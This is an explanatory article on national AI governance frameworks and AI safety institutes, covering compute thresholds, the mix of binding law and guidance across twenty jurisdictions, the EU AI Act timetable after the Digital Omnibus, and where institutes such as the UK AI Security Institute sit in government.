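# National AI governance frameworks and the role of AI safety institutes

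## What a national AI governance framework and an AI safety institute are

A national AI governance framework is the set of laws, guidance, strategies, funding and public bodies through which a country steers artificial intelligence. Some parts bind companies, while others only advise them. Much of the daily work falls to ministries, regulators and standards bodies that are older than the technology. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers places that have no leading AI developer of their own, and found that four in five of the governing bodies it mapped hold mandates that predate general-purpose AI.

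AI safety institutes are newer than governance frameworks. They are state-backed bodies, under various official names, that test advanced AI models and study their risks. About a dozen jurisdictions have set one up or promised to. Most of these institutes can learn a good deal about a model but have no legal authority over the company that built it. A government's ability to act on a risk therefore depends on how its institute connects to the rest of the framework.

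### What a framework contains

The strongest instrument is a statute, a law that a legislature passes. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, puts duties on companies that train the largest models. Although it is a state law, it matters well beyond California because several leading American developers have their headquarters there.

In most countries, a regulation is a set of detailed rules that a minister or agency makes under powers granted by a statute. In the European Union, a regulation is a law, such as the EU AI Act of 2024, that applies directly in every member state.

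Guidelines describe good practice without creating a legal duty. Canada, for example, has a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI systems. A strategy sets out a government's aims and spending. In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in June 2026, the federal industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, promises a "responsible, safe, and sovereign" AI industry. A technical standard specifies requirements closely enough for an auditor to check them. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, sets such requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Following the standard is voluntary, but a government can require it in a law or a purchasing contract.

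Canada also shows why it is a mistake to judge a framework by its statute. In the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), ministers presented the new institute as part of a strategy that also included the voluntary code and a proposed law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The bill lapsed in January 2025 without passing, but the rest of the strategy continued. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Canada federal government releases refreshed national AI strategy*, the 2026 strategy added $50 million for the institute to evaluate models, work on watermarks for AI-generated content, a "Canadian Trusted AI Certification" programme, and more support for AI standards. None of these measures replaces the enforceable duties that the Act would have created.

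### General-purpose models, frontier models and compute

Much of this activity concerns general-purpose AI models. The EU AI Act's definition covers a model that learns from a large amount of data by self-supervision (predicting missing parts of the data, without human labels), can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many products. A chatbot, a coding tool and a hospital's note-taking software may all run on the same model. Training determines much of what the model can do, and every product built on it inherits those abilities. In an example from Schwab and colleagues, a model's ability to produce sexual imagery of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, but the images may appear wherever people can use the model. This is the case for rules on the model itself, separate from rules on its uses.

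A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. The governments at the first AI safety summit in 2023 described the frontier this way, by comparison with "today's most advanced models". The models that fit this description change every few months, which is awkward for legislators, who have to tell companies in advance whether a law covers them.

Training compute gives a fixed number instead. It is the total count of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. For large language models, engineers usually estimate it as

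C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens comes to about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or roughly 10²⁶ operations. California drew its line there: under Senate Bill 53 a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk at a tenth of that figure, 10²⁵.

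Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can calculate it before training ends, and outsiders can estimate it without testing the model. But it measures the scale of training, and reflects danger only indirectly. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability, so a fixed threshold gradually fails to cover models that the people who set it would have wanted to include.

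Compute also separates the few countries that host frontier developers from the rest. Schwab and colleagues applied California's compute threshold to two developers of general-purpose models, Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada, and estimated that both fall below it. Most governments with a safety institute therefore deal with frontier models made abroad, by companies they cannot license or tax.

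### Testing a model and regulating its maker

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. For example, Britain's safety institute, the AI Security Institute, compared the hacking skills of open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) with those of closed models. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

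A minister might find that alarming, but it is a fact about some models and doesn't oblige anyone to do anything. Regulation applies to the company. A law sets a duty, and if the company fails to meet it, an official can demand information, impose a fine or stop a release. A government can study models without regulating companies, and vice versa. The EU AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, is unusual in doing both.

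### How the institutes arose

AI safety institutes follow a British model. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million, to focus its work on the most advanced models. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, the same month it held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The declaration that governments signed there named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern. Testing seemed urgent because, according to the declaration, nobody fully understood what the models could do, which made their risks hard to predict.

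The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. The EU launched its AI Office in early 2024, three years after it began work on AI legislation. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders agreed to link such bodies in an international network. Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute* lists eleven participants: the EU and three of its members (France, Germany and Italy), the UK, the US, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. Members did not need to have an institute. Australia counts as a founding member, but its Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in a statement on cooperation with Canada, was still promising to establish one in the first half of 2026.

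Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre in May 2024. Canada opened its institute that November, shortly before the network's first meeting. The Canadian government's reason had as much to do with the adoption of AI as with its dangers. The Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, describes safety as critical to public trust in AI.

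### The first wave, as it looked in 2024

The best-known description of the early institutes comes from Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*. They counted seven jurisdictions with such a body and picked out three, the UK, the US and Japan, as a "first wave" with a common design. All three were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, and none had regulatory powers. The authors sorted their work into three functions:

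- **Research and testing.** The British institute had tested models for help with cyberattacks, for expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, for the ability to act autonomously, and for resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards.
- **Standards.** The institutes turned technical knowledge into guidelines and protocols for others to follow. The US institute's main product of this kind was a draft guide for developers on managing the risk that people misuse their models.
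- **Cooperation.** The institutes acted as a bridge between governments, companies and researchers, and signed agreements with one another to share methods and information.

The institutes' work all involved evaluations: research produced the tests, standards made them repeatable, and cooperation let one country use another's results. Japan's institute had planned to rely on such cooperation, saying that it would do no research and development of its own and would draw on its partners' evaluations.

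Araujo and colleagues thought the institutes' lack of powers was partly an advantage, because a small group of specialists that cannot impose fines needs fewer procedures and makes fewer political enemies. They also suggested that being part of government helped the institutes negotiate access to models, because a company that refused might bring stronger rules on itself. That leverage lasts only as long as developers believe legislation could follow, so it should weaken wherever a government rules legislation out.

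They also recorded three complaints from other analysts. Some thought the institutes were so specialised that they might neglect fairness and bias, or national competitiveness. Others thought the institutes duplicated the work of existing standards bodies, and others worried that closeness to the companies would make the institutes less impartial.

The study describes very young organisations and relies on what they had announced. Only the UK had published significant evaluation work by then; the US had detailed plans and about a dozen staff. The three functions are best read as what the founders intended, and the institutes' roles have since changed. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described the American body as playing a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment, which brings it much closer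 to release decisions than the 2024 design did.

### From "safety" to other words

The UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, the responsible department said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. *UK AI Security Institute tackles AI* reports a speech in which the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, called the changes a "logical next step" that would help the economy grow. He also announced a new team to work with the interior ministry on criminal misuse. The institute's technical work seems to have changed less than its name. It had tested for cyber, chemical and biological risks from the start, and it still lists alignment and control, meaning how to keep AI systems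 to human intentions, among its research subjects.

The American changes went further. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and presented this as a turn away from regulation and towards helping American companies innovate. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes it in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research on commercial systems.

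"Super intelligence" is the administration's new general term for AI, so the phrase does not mean that the centre deals only with machines cleverer than people. The White House uses the term throughout *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. NIST uses it as the heading above the long-standing AI Risk Management Framework on *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that the agency revised in September 2026.

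Canada has kept "safety" in its institute's name. Canada and the UK renewed their partnership in October 2026 and both described it as a partnership on AI security, but Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) still refers to the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The distinction may matter less in a bilingual country, since the institute's French name uses *sécurité*, which covers both English words. The two labels also overlap in practice. The UK gives fraud as an example of a security risk, while the department's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* page lists it among the risks that AI safety research should address.

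The network of institutes dropped the word too and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The main national bodies, with their latest names, are these:

| Jurisdiction | Body | History of the name |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | AI Safety Institute until February 2025 |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | US AI Safety Institute, then CAISI from June 2025 |
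| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Unchanged; also abbreviated CAISI |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Founded under this name in February 2024 |
| South Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | In use in a July 2026 agreement with Canada |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | The Digital Trust Centre took on the role in May 2024 |
| European Union | EU AI Office | Never called a safety institute; also a regulator |
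| France | National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) | Created in 2025; an AI Evaluation Center represented France in 2024 |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Planned for the first half of 2026 |

A body's name does not reliably show what it does in a given year. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the American centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The centre was still issuing guidance, and NIST has a draft from it open for comment until February 2027 on how to evaluate "uplift", the extra ability an AI system gives a person attempting a task.

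### From a duty to an action

A more useful way to compare countries is to follow one risk through the system. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could help an amateur attack a power grid. For a government to prevent the harm, five things have to happen in order. First, a law, or at least an agreement, must require the developer to have the model checked. Second, someone outside the company must get access to the model early enough, and with enough freedom, to examine it properly. Third, that person or body must run a test that can reveal the danger. Fourth, the testers must reach a finding clear enough for a non-specialist to rely on. Fifth, someone who receives the finding must be able to delay the release, order a change or warn those who run the grid.

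One body need not do all five. An institute can test and a regulator can act, provided that the institute's findings reach the regulator. Doing one of the five well does not make up for missing another. Skilled testers find nothing without access, and a regulator that has no testers does not know when to impose its fines, however large. Developers can also grant access voluntarily, as they did for the first institutes, but they can then withdraw it. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined, governments had set up almost every evaluation body without power to act on its findings, which was the most common gap among these bodies.

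## How countries divide AI rules between law and guidance

The legal form of a country's rules determines whether a developer must have its model checked. Most countries mix binding law (statutes and regulations) with soft law (guidance, codes and standards), and little of what they have written about general-purpose AI is binding.

### A count of the rules in twenty jurisdictions

The best evidence on the proportions of law and guidance comes from Schwab and colleagues, who read primary legal texts from twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, in June and July 2026. They left out the United States and China.

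Their unit of counting was the provision, normally one section of an official document. A document qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a subclass of it, such as generative AI, or if it told someone to deal with a risk specific to such models. The 101 documents that qualified include statutes, guidelines, national strategies and bills still before a parliament. They yielded 382 provisions in four areas:

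- assessing systemic risk, meaning harm severe enough to disrupt a whole sector or cause a disaster
- evaluating models, or verifying claims about them
- prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and watching for breaches
- reporting serious incidents

The dataset also includes 205 recorded absences, each from a completed search that found no provision. These records let readers distinguish countries that have no rule from countries that nobody searched. The dataset stops at 30 July 2026.

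Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22 percent) are in binding law that is in force. The EU has 26 of these, Brazil 18, the United Kingdom 12 and South Korea 8. Seven other jurisdictions share the remaining 21.

Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision in force. This count somewhat overstates the gap because it includes France and Germany, where the EU AI Act binds companies directly. It also seems to include the United Arab Emirates, whose only binding provisions come from a financial free zone in Dubai. The other seven (Chile, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Switzerland) have no binding law on general-purpose AI from any source.

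However, the 22 percent overstates how much the law requires of companies that build models. Brazil's binding provisions concern crime, the courts and elections. The UK's twelve binding provisions are all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none places a duty on providers of general-purpose models. How much a government publishes is also a poor guide to how much it requires. South Korea has 16 provisions to the UK's 44, but half of South Korea's are binding, including a definition of the models covered, a compute threshold, and duties to assess and test.

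A document's wording can also mislead readers about whether it is binding. Schwab and colleagues found 94 provisions phrased as requirements, most of them outside binding law. A purchasing guideline, for example, may use "must" throughout but bind only companies that want to sell to the government. Another 181 provisions are recommendations, and more than half of those rest only on the issuing body's authority to publish them. Only five of the twenty binding documents define the class of models they cover, compared with nearly half of the non-binding ones.

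The study covers only what rules require on paper, so it cannot show whether anyone obeys them. It leaves out defence and national security, where governments often do not publish their rules and a missing document does not prove that no rule exists. The four areas and their thresholds derive partly from the EU AI Act, which helps the EU's rules look complete. Because the researchers made one record per section, a long document counts for more than a short one, even if its contents are weak. They also chose the jurisdictions for variety, so the percentages do not describe the world.

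Claude Opus, a language model, helped extract 471 of the 587 records, including 98 from translated texts. A researcher checked every record against the source, and outside experts reviewed the results for each jurisdiction. Errors are most likely in the Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean texts, because nobody on the team had working fluency in those languages, and Korea is one of the most important cases. The headline figures are probably more reliable than the detailed classifications, since it is easier to tell a statute from a guideline than to classify the risk that a paragraph addresses.

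### Six arrangements

Schwab and colleagues also looked at how each jurisdiction's documents fit together, and found six recurring legal architectures.

South Korea bases its AI rules on one economy-wide statute, the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of a Trust Foundation, usually called the AI Basic Act. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, the Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026. The Decree sets details that the Act leaves open, such as the compute threshold and the scope of the national defence exemption. South Korea is the only jurisdiction in the sample with detailed binding rules under its own general AI statute.

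France and Germany get their binding rules from the EU AI Act, and each government adds soft law and strategy. Switzerland is in a similar position, though it is not in the EU. It has only one document in the dataset, which the study's expert reviewer attributed to reliance on the Act's reach outside the EU.

The UK and Australia have no general AI statute, and their rules are spread across many documents. The UK has sixteen: two sector-specific statutes, two strategies, and twelve pieces of guidance or other non-binding text. Australia has thirteen, ten of which are soft law. Singapore is similar, with thirteen documents and a largely voluntary framework.

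Kenya's national AI strategy sets out where policy should go, but the bill that would give the strategy legal force is still in committee. Brazil's general AI bill is also still before Congress, where it has been since May 2023, but three narrower binding instruments are already in force.

Taiwan and the UAE set binding AI rules sector by sector. Taiwan has two sectoral statutes and, since July 2026, a non-binding general framework for classifying AI risks. In the UAE, the binding rules are data protection regulations in the Dubai International Financial Centre, and everything at the federal level is guidance or strategy.

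Chile and Nigeria each have one bill in the dataset and nothing in force. Two Chilean experts consulted for the research expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form, because the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

The bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would place the most demanding duties on developers anywhere outside the EU, while several countries with larger AI industries prefer voluntary rules. In Chile, universities, businesses and civil society groups all opposed the government's text at public hearings, which does not fit well with the explanation that strict rules are easier to propose where there is no domestic industry to protect. Schwab and colleagues do not settle what explains the pattern.

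The six types also leave some countries unplaced. Japan is the most important of these because it has an AI statute but no binding law in the dataset. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 as relying on guidance, information requests and public disclosure, with no penalties for private companies. The Act is probably missing from the mapping because it addresses AI in general and contains nothing specific to general-purpose models.

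### The United States and China

The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on AI. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, federal policy consists largely of executive orders, agencies' existing powers, government purchasing and voluntary standards. These do not amount to a general set of duties for companies. A new president can reverse an executive order in a day. In January 2025 the Trump administration revoked the order that had directed federal work on AI safety, then issued another that called for a plan to remove barriers to AI development. The resulting plan, published that July, contains more than 90 actions.

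In the United States, many of the binding rules come from the states. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, was the first state statute aimed at developers of frontier models. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, defined by both revenue and training compute. They must publish transparency reports and a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The Act also protects whistleblowers. It mostly requires developers to tell the public and the state how they handle risk, and leaves most of the choice of precautions to them.

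China has relied on binding AI rules for longer, and its rules have different aims. *Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (Kulothungan and Gupta, 2025) notes that they require providers to moderate content and control misinformation. The main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content, and a mandatory national standard specifies how to apply them.

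China's 2023 measures apply when a company offers a service to the public, and they contain no compute threshold. A laboratory can therefore train a very large model and use it internally without being covered. The EU and California base their rules on the model and its size, so they can cover risks unrelated to what a chatbot tells the public.

### The EU timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The EU AI Act has two main parts. The first regulates AI systems according to their use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. It classifies other uses as high-risk, such as sorting job applications or scoring people for loans. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep documentation and arrange for human oversight. The second part covers general-purpose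 models, whatever their use.

In July 2026 the EU changed the Act through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, it entered into force on 27 July, days before the main high-risk duties would have begun. The leasing industry federation Leaseurope sets out the new high-risk dates, and the full timetable is now this:

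| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the general-purpose model duties; transparency rules |
| December 2026 | A ninth prohibition, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
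| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems inside products |

The preamble to the Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the reasons for the changes. The technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were late, and so were the national bodies meant to supervise them. Compliance had also become a heavier burden than legislators expected. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real. In her view, the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the EU has only given itself more time.

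The EU postponed its rules on uses of AI but not the duties on general-purpose models, which it has started to enforce. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the Omnibus expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began.

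### One model under five sets of rules

Suppose a company trains a language model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Training takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. The company offers the model in the EU, California, South Korea, Japan and the UK.

In the EU, the model is at three times the 10²⁵ threshold, so the law presumes that it carries systemic risk. The company must notify the Commission. It may argue that its model is an exception, but it has to prove this. Unless it succeeds, it must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. It must also meet the duties that apply to general-purpose models of any size, which cover documentation, information for companies that build on the model, and copyright.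 *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

The company can show that it complies by signing the 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which describes the required risk management in far more detail than the Act. Signing is voluntary, and the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to extend a code to everyone. The most detailed rules on frontier models in the Schwab sample therefore bind only the companies that sign.

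In California, the same model is not a frontier model under Senate Bill 53 because it was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the company has no obligations under that law for it.

Korea's compute threshold is also 10²⁶, but under the Enforcement Decree a model that reaches it counts as high-performance AI only if it also meets two other conditions, one on how advanced it is and one on how severe its effects are. In the EU, crossing the compute threshold is enough to place a model in the regulated class unless the provider can successfully argue that it doesn't belong there. The Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that, according to the Korean government, no model in the world had yet reached Korea's threshold.

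South Korea's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a cumulative total, as the law firm Cooley (2026) reports. Some accounts misstate the unit, including the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, which describes it as operations per second, a measure of computer speed.

The company still has duties under Korean law if its model is below the threshold. The Act covers both AI developers and those who use AI to provide services, according to another law firm, Shin & Kim. A generative AI service must meet transparency requirements. If the model is used in a "high-impact" service, which may include recruitment or loan screening, the operator must explain the service's results, prepare a plan to protect users, provide for human intervention and document its safety measures. This category may be small in practice. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported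 that, in the government's view, no domestic service yet fell into it.

Japan has no compute threshold. Officials can offer AI companies guidance, ask them for information and publish their findings, but they cannot fine them under the AI Promotion Act. A 2026 purchasing guideline requires companies that want to sell to the Japanese government to complete check sheets and have their systems tested.

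In the UK, a company has no legal duties as the provider of a general-purpose AI model. It may have duties under the Online Safety Act if it runs a service the Act covers, and it can voluntarily offer the model to the AI Security Institute for testing.

| Jurisdiction | Compute threshold | Position of a 3 × 10²⁵ model | What the company owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 10²⁵ | Above | Evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, documentation |
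| California | 10²⁶ | Below | Nothing under Senate Bill 53 |
| South Korea | 10²⁶, plus two other conditions | Below | Transparency for generative AI; further duties if the use is high-impact |
| Japan | None | Not relevant | No duty backed by a penalty under the AI Promotion Act |
| UK | None | Not relevant | No duty as a model provider |

Now suppose the company trains a successor with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly seven times as many. In California, the company must meet the duties on large frontier developers if its revenue is high enough. In Korea, the new model meets one of the three conditions. Nothing changes for the company in the EU, Japan or the UK.

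### The case for guidance and the case for statute

Supporters of guidance usually argue first that it is faster than law. A ministry can publish guidance on its own authority, while a bill may spend years in a legislature, as Brazil's and Chile's have. But guidance achieves little if the most important companies ignore it. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that Canada's voluntary code carries little weight because major frontier developers have not signed it.

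Guidance is also easier to revise than law. When the EU found its high-risk deadlines unworkable, it needed a new regulation, agreed between the Parliament and the member states, to move them. A ministry that had issued the same requirements as a guideline could have changed the dates itself. But a statute can set the duty and leave the parts likely to change to lower-level rules. Korea put its compute threshold in a decree for roughly this purpose, and both Korea and the EU let an authority designate a model that the threshold would miss. Few governments have used this option so far. Only six of the 101 documents in the Schwab dataset are detailed binding rules made under a statute, and of those six, only the Korean decree belongs to a general AI law.

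That solution also has a weakness, because a statute can create a duty but leave later rules to specify how it works, as Prabhakar and colleagues point out. If those rules are late, companies have a legal duty without knowing how to meet it, which is roughly what happened with the EU's high-risk standards.

A third advantage of guidance is that it can be fitted to particular sectors. A bank supervisor already knows the banks, receives their reports and can raise a problem at the next inspection. Schwab and colleagues found 21 provisions on general-purpose AI from financial authorities, none of them in a statute. They judged 15 of these enforceable in practice because a supervisor with real powers had issued them. Companies in some countries treat such guidance almost as law.

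Sectoral regulators have authority only over the companies they supervise. A financial regulator can tell a bank how to use a model, but it has no authority over the developer that trained it. Of the 97 sectoral provisions in the dataset, 25 apply to providers. Only four of those concern evaluation of the general-purpose model itself, and none of the four is enforceable. Sectoral guidance may be the best way to govern how a hospital or a bank uses AI, but it does little to address a dangerous ability that a model acquired in training.

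One argument for statute is that it gives companies certainty. The company in the example knows before release which side of the EU line it is on. If its competitors are also over the line, they face the same duties, so caution puts it at less of a disadvantage. But a statute gives certainty only if its terms are clear and its deadlines do not change. The Omnibus had to rewrite the definition of a "safety component" because providers could not tell from the original whether their systems were high-risk. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 then learned they had at least sixteen more months.

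South Korea's AI law has met a similar objection. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, criticises definitions broad enough to cover ordinary tools, blunt compute thresholds, and reporting duties that measure paperwork instead of performance. A government could address these criticisms with narrower definitions and better tests, so they concern how to write the law more than whether to have one.

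Supporters of guidance find the argument from reach harder to answer. Only a duty on the developer applies during training, when a model acquires its abilities. Schwab and colleagues found that just two jurisdictions in their sample, the EU and South Korea, have binding, economy-wide duties on providers to assess systemic risk. Governments elsewhere can only ask providers to make these assessments.

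Some doubt that such laws work when the developer is abroad. The analyst Anton Leicht, cited by Schwab and colleagues, argues that EU enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that countries without such developers would do better to govern how people use the models. Another objection in the same study is that an AI developer can often keep one model for all markets and write extra documents for Europe, in which case people elsewhere gain little from the European rule. By contrast, when the EU's data protection law took effect, companies rebuilt their systems and then used the new versions everywhere.

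Whether a rule changes AI models outside its own market depends on what it requires. If it requires a risk report, the developer can write one for that market alone. If it requires a safeguard inside the model, keeping that safeguard in every version may be cheaper than maintaining a separate version for Europe. The safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice mostly concern the model itself, so they are more likely to spread than paperwork requirements.

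## Where a safety institute sits in government

Governments more often give AI work to an existing public body than create a new one. Schwab and colleagues recorded 144 public bodies with a part in governing general-purpose AI across twenty jurisdictions, and nearly four in five existed before they took on AI. Governments created 31 of the 144 for AI. Another 84 are older bodies that later received a formal AI mandate, and 29 are older bodies whose work reaches AI without one.

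Ministries and departments are the largest group, with 53 bodies, followed by 33 sectoral regulators, 21 advisory bodies and 15 data protection authorities. The researchers classed nine as dedicated AI regulators, but one of these, the UK's AI Security Institute, is not a regulator. The count includes only bodies named in the documents studied, and it records their legal mandates but not their funding or technical skill. One of the 31 new bodies, an AI commissioner's office in Kenya, exists only in a bill.

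Most safety institutes are new, but each has a host organization that employs its staff or holds its budget. The institute usually has to follow the host's rules on pay, secrecy and appointments.

### The hosts compared

Governments placed the early institutes in very different organizations, as the think tank CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained* showed in 2024. The UK built its institute inside a ministry. The United States put its own in NIST, which develops measurement methods and technical standards, and the EU AI Office is part of DG Connect, the European Commission's department for digital policy. Japan housed its institute in its Information-technology Promotion Agency. France's first evaluation centre was a joint project of Inria, a computer science institute, and LNE, a national testing laboratory. CFG left out South Korea, which had announced too little at the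 time and later opened its institute within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded research body.

The UK figures in the table are from 2026. The other budgets date from 2022 to 2024, so they show the institutes' early funding and may differ from current spending. A body with an empty cell may still publish a figure.

| Body | Host | Legal basis | Budget | Staff | Main tasks |
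|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office, a ministry | No statute | £66 million a year | About 200, over 100 of them technical | Testing models, research on risks and safeguards, advice to ministers |
| US centre (CAISSI, called CAISI until 2026) | NIST, a standards agency | Decision of the Commerce Department | $10 million (2024–25) | About a dozen (2024) | Testing, guidance, joint research with industry |
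| EU AI Office | European Commission (DG Connect) | EU AI Act | €46.5 million to set up (2024) | | Supervising general-purpose models, codes of practice, evaluation |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | | | | Evaluation methods, research on standards, international coordination |
| Korea AI Safety Institute | ETRI, a research institute | AI Basic Act | | | Evaluation and safety research |
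| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre, in a university | | S$50 million to set up (2022) | | Testing, safe model design, checks on AI-generated content |
| France's INESIA | Network of existing bodies | | | | Evaluation and research |

How long funding lasts can matter as much as the amount. CFG noted that the American institute's funds came through NIST, whose budget Congress sets each year, while Canada had promised its institute C$50 million over five years. The UK committed to keeping annual funding at its 2024–25 level until 2030. The AI Security Institute now puts that funding at £66 million per financial year.

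A basis in legislation makes an institute harder to close or redirect. The AI Act assigns tasks to the EU AI Office, so closing the Office or changing its purpose would probably require new legislation. The British and American governments gave their institutes new names and priorities without passing a law.

### The UK institute's move to the Cabinet Office

The UK's AI Security Institute was, for most of its existence, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, divided DSIT's work among other departments. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for the institute passes to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. In October the institute's website still listed it as part of DSIT, although the Cabinet Office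 was already announcing its senior appointments.

The move brings the institute closer to the people who could act on an urgent warning. The same reorganisation created an AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office to run the government's overall AI strategy. Jade Leung, who had helped build the institute, stepped down as its chief technology officer in September and became the institute's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

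Closeness also has a drawback, because the Cabinet Office, which hosts the institute, now leads the adoption of AI across the civil service. If the institute found a serious fault in a model that departments were already using, the finding would embarrass its own host. Leung's earlier posts show how one person can be involved in both testing AI and promoting it. While she was the institute's chief technology officer, she was also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the AI minister credited her with establishing "AI Growth Zones", areas that the government has chosen for AI investment. Nothing suggests that this influenced the institute's tests, but outsiders have little means of checking because the institute is part of government.

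The trade groups techUK and Startup Coalition preferred the old arrangement for a different reason. They valued having one department that understood the technology sector, and before the announcement they warned in an open letter that splitting up work such as the institute's "risks slowing momentum and investment" (quoted in pharmaphorum's *New UK PM shuts down science and tech department*).

### Who appoints the head

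The UK institute has two equal leaders. The chief research officer is responsible for scientific direction, and the director for policy, national security and operations. *Director AISI*, the AI Security Institute's job advert from June 2026, offered a salary of £100,000 to £162,500 and asked the successful candidate to stay for at least three years, though this is not contractually binding. As a civil servant, the director has ordinary civil service employment protections but, unlike the heads of many independent regulators, no term of office fixed in law.

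The director's post has changed hands quickly. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that the founding director, Oliver Ilott, was promoted within DSIT and that Adam Beaumont, former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him as interim director. In August 2026 the job went to Henry de Zoete, a long-standing government adviser who had helped set up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Both successors already knew government well, which helps a director get a minister's attention but is a weaker qualification for giving ministers unwelcome advice.

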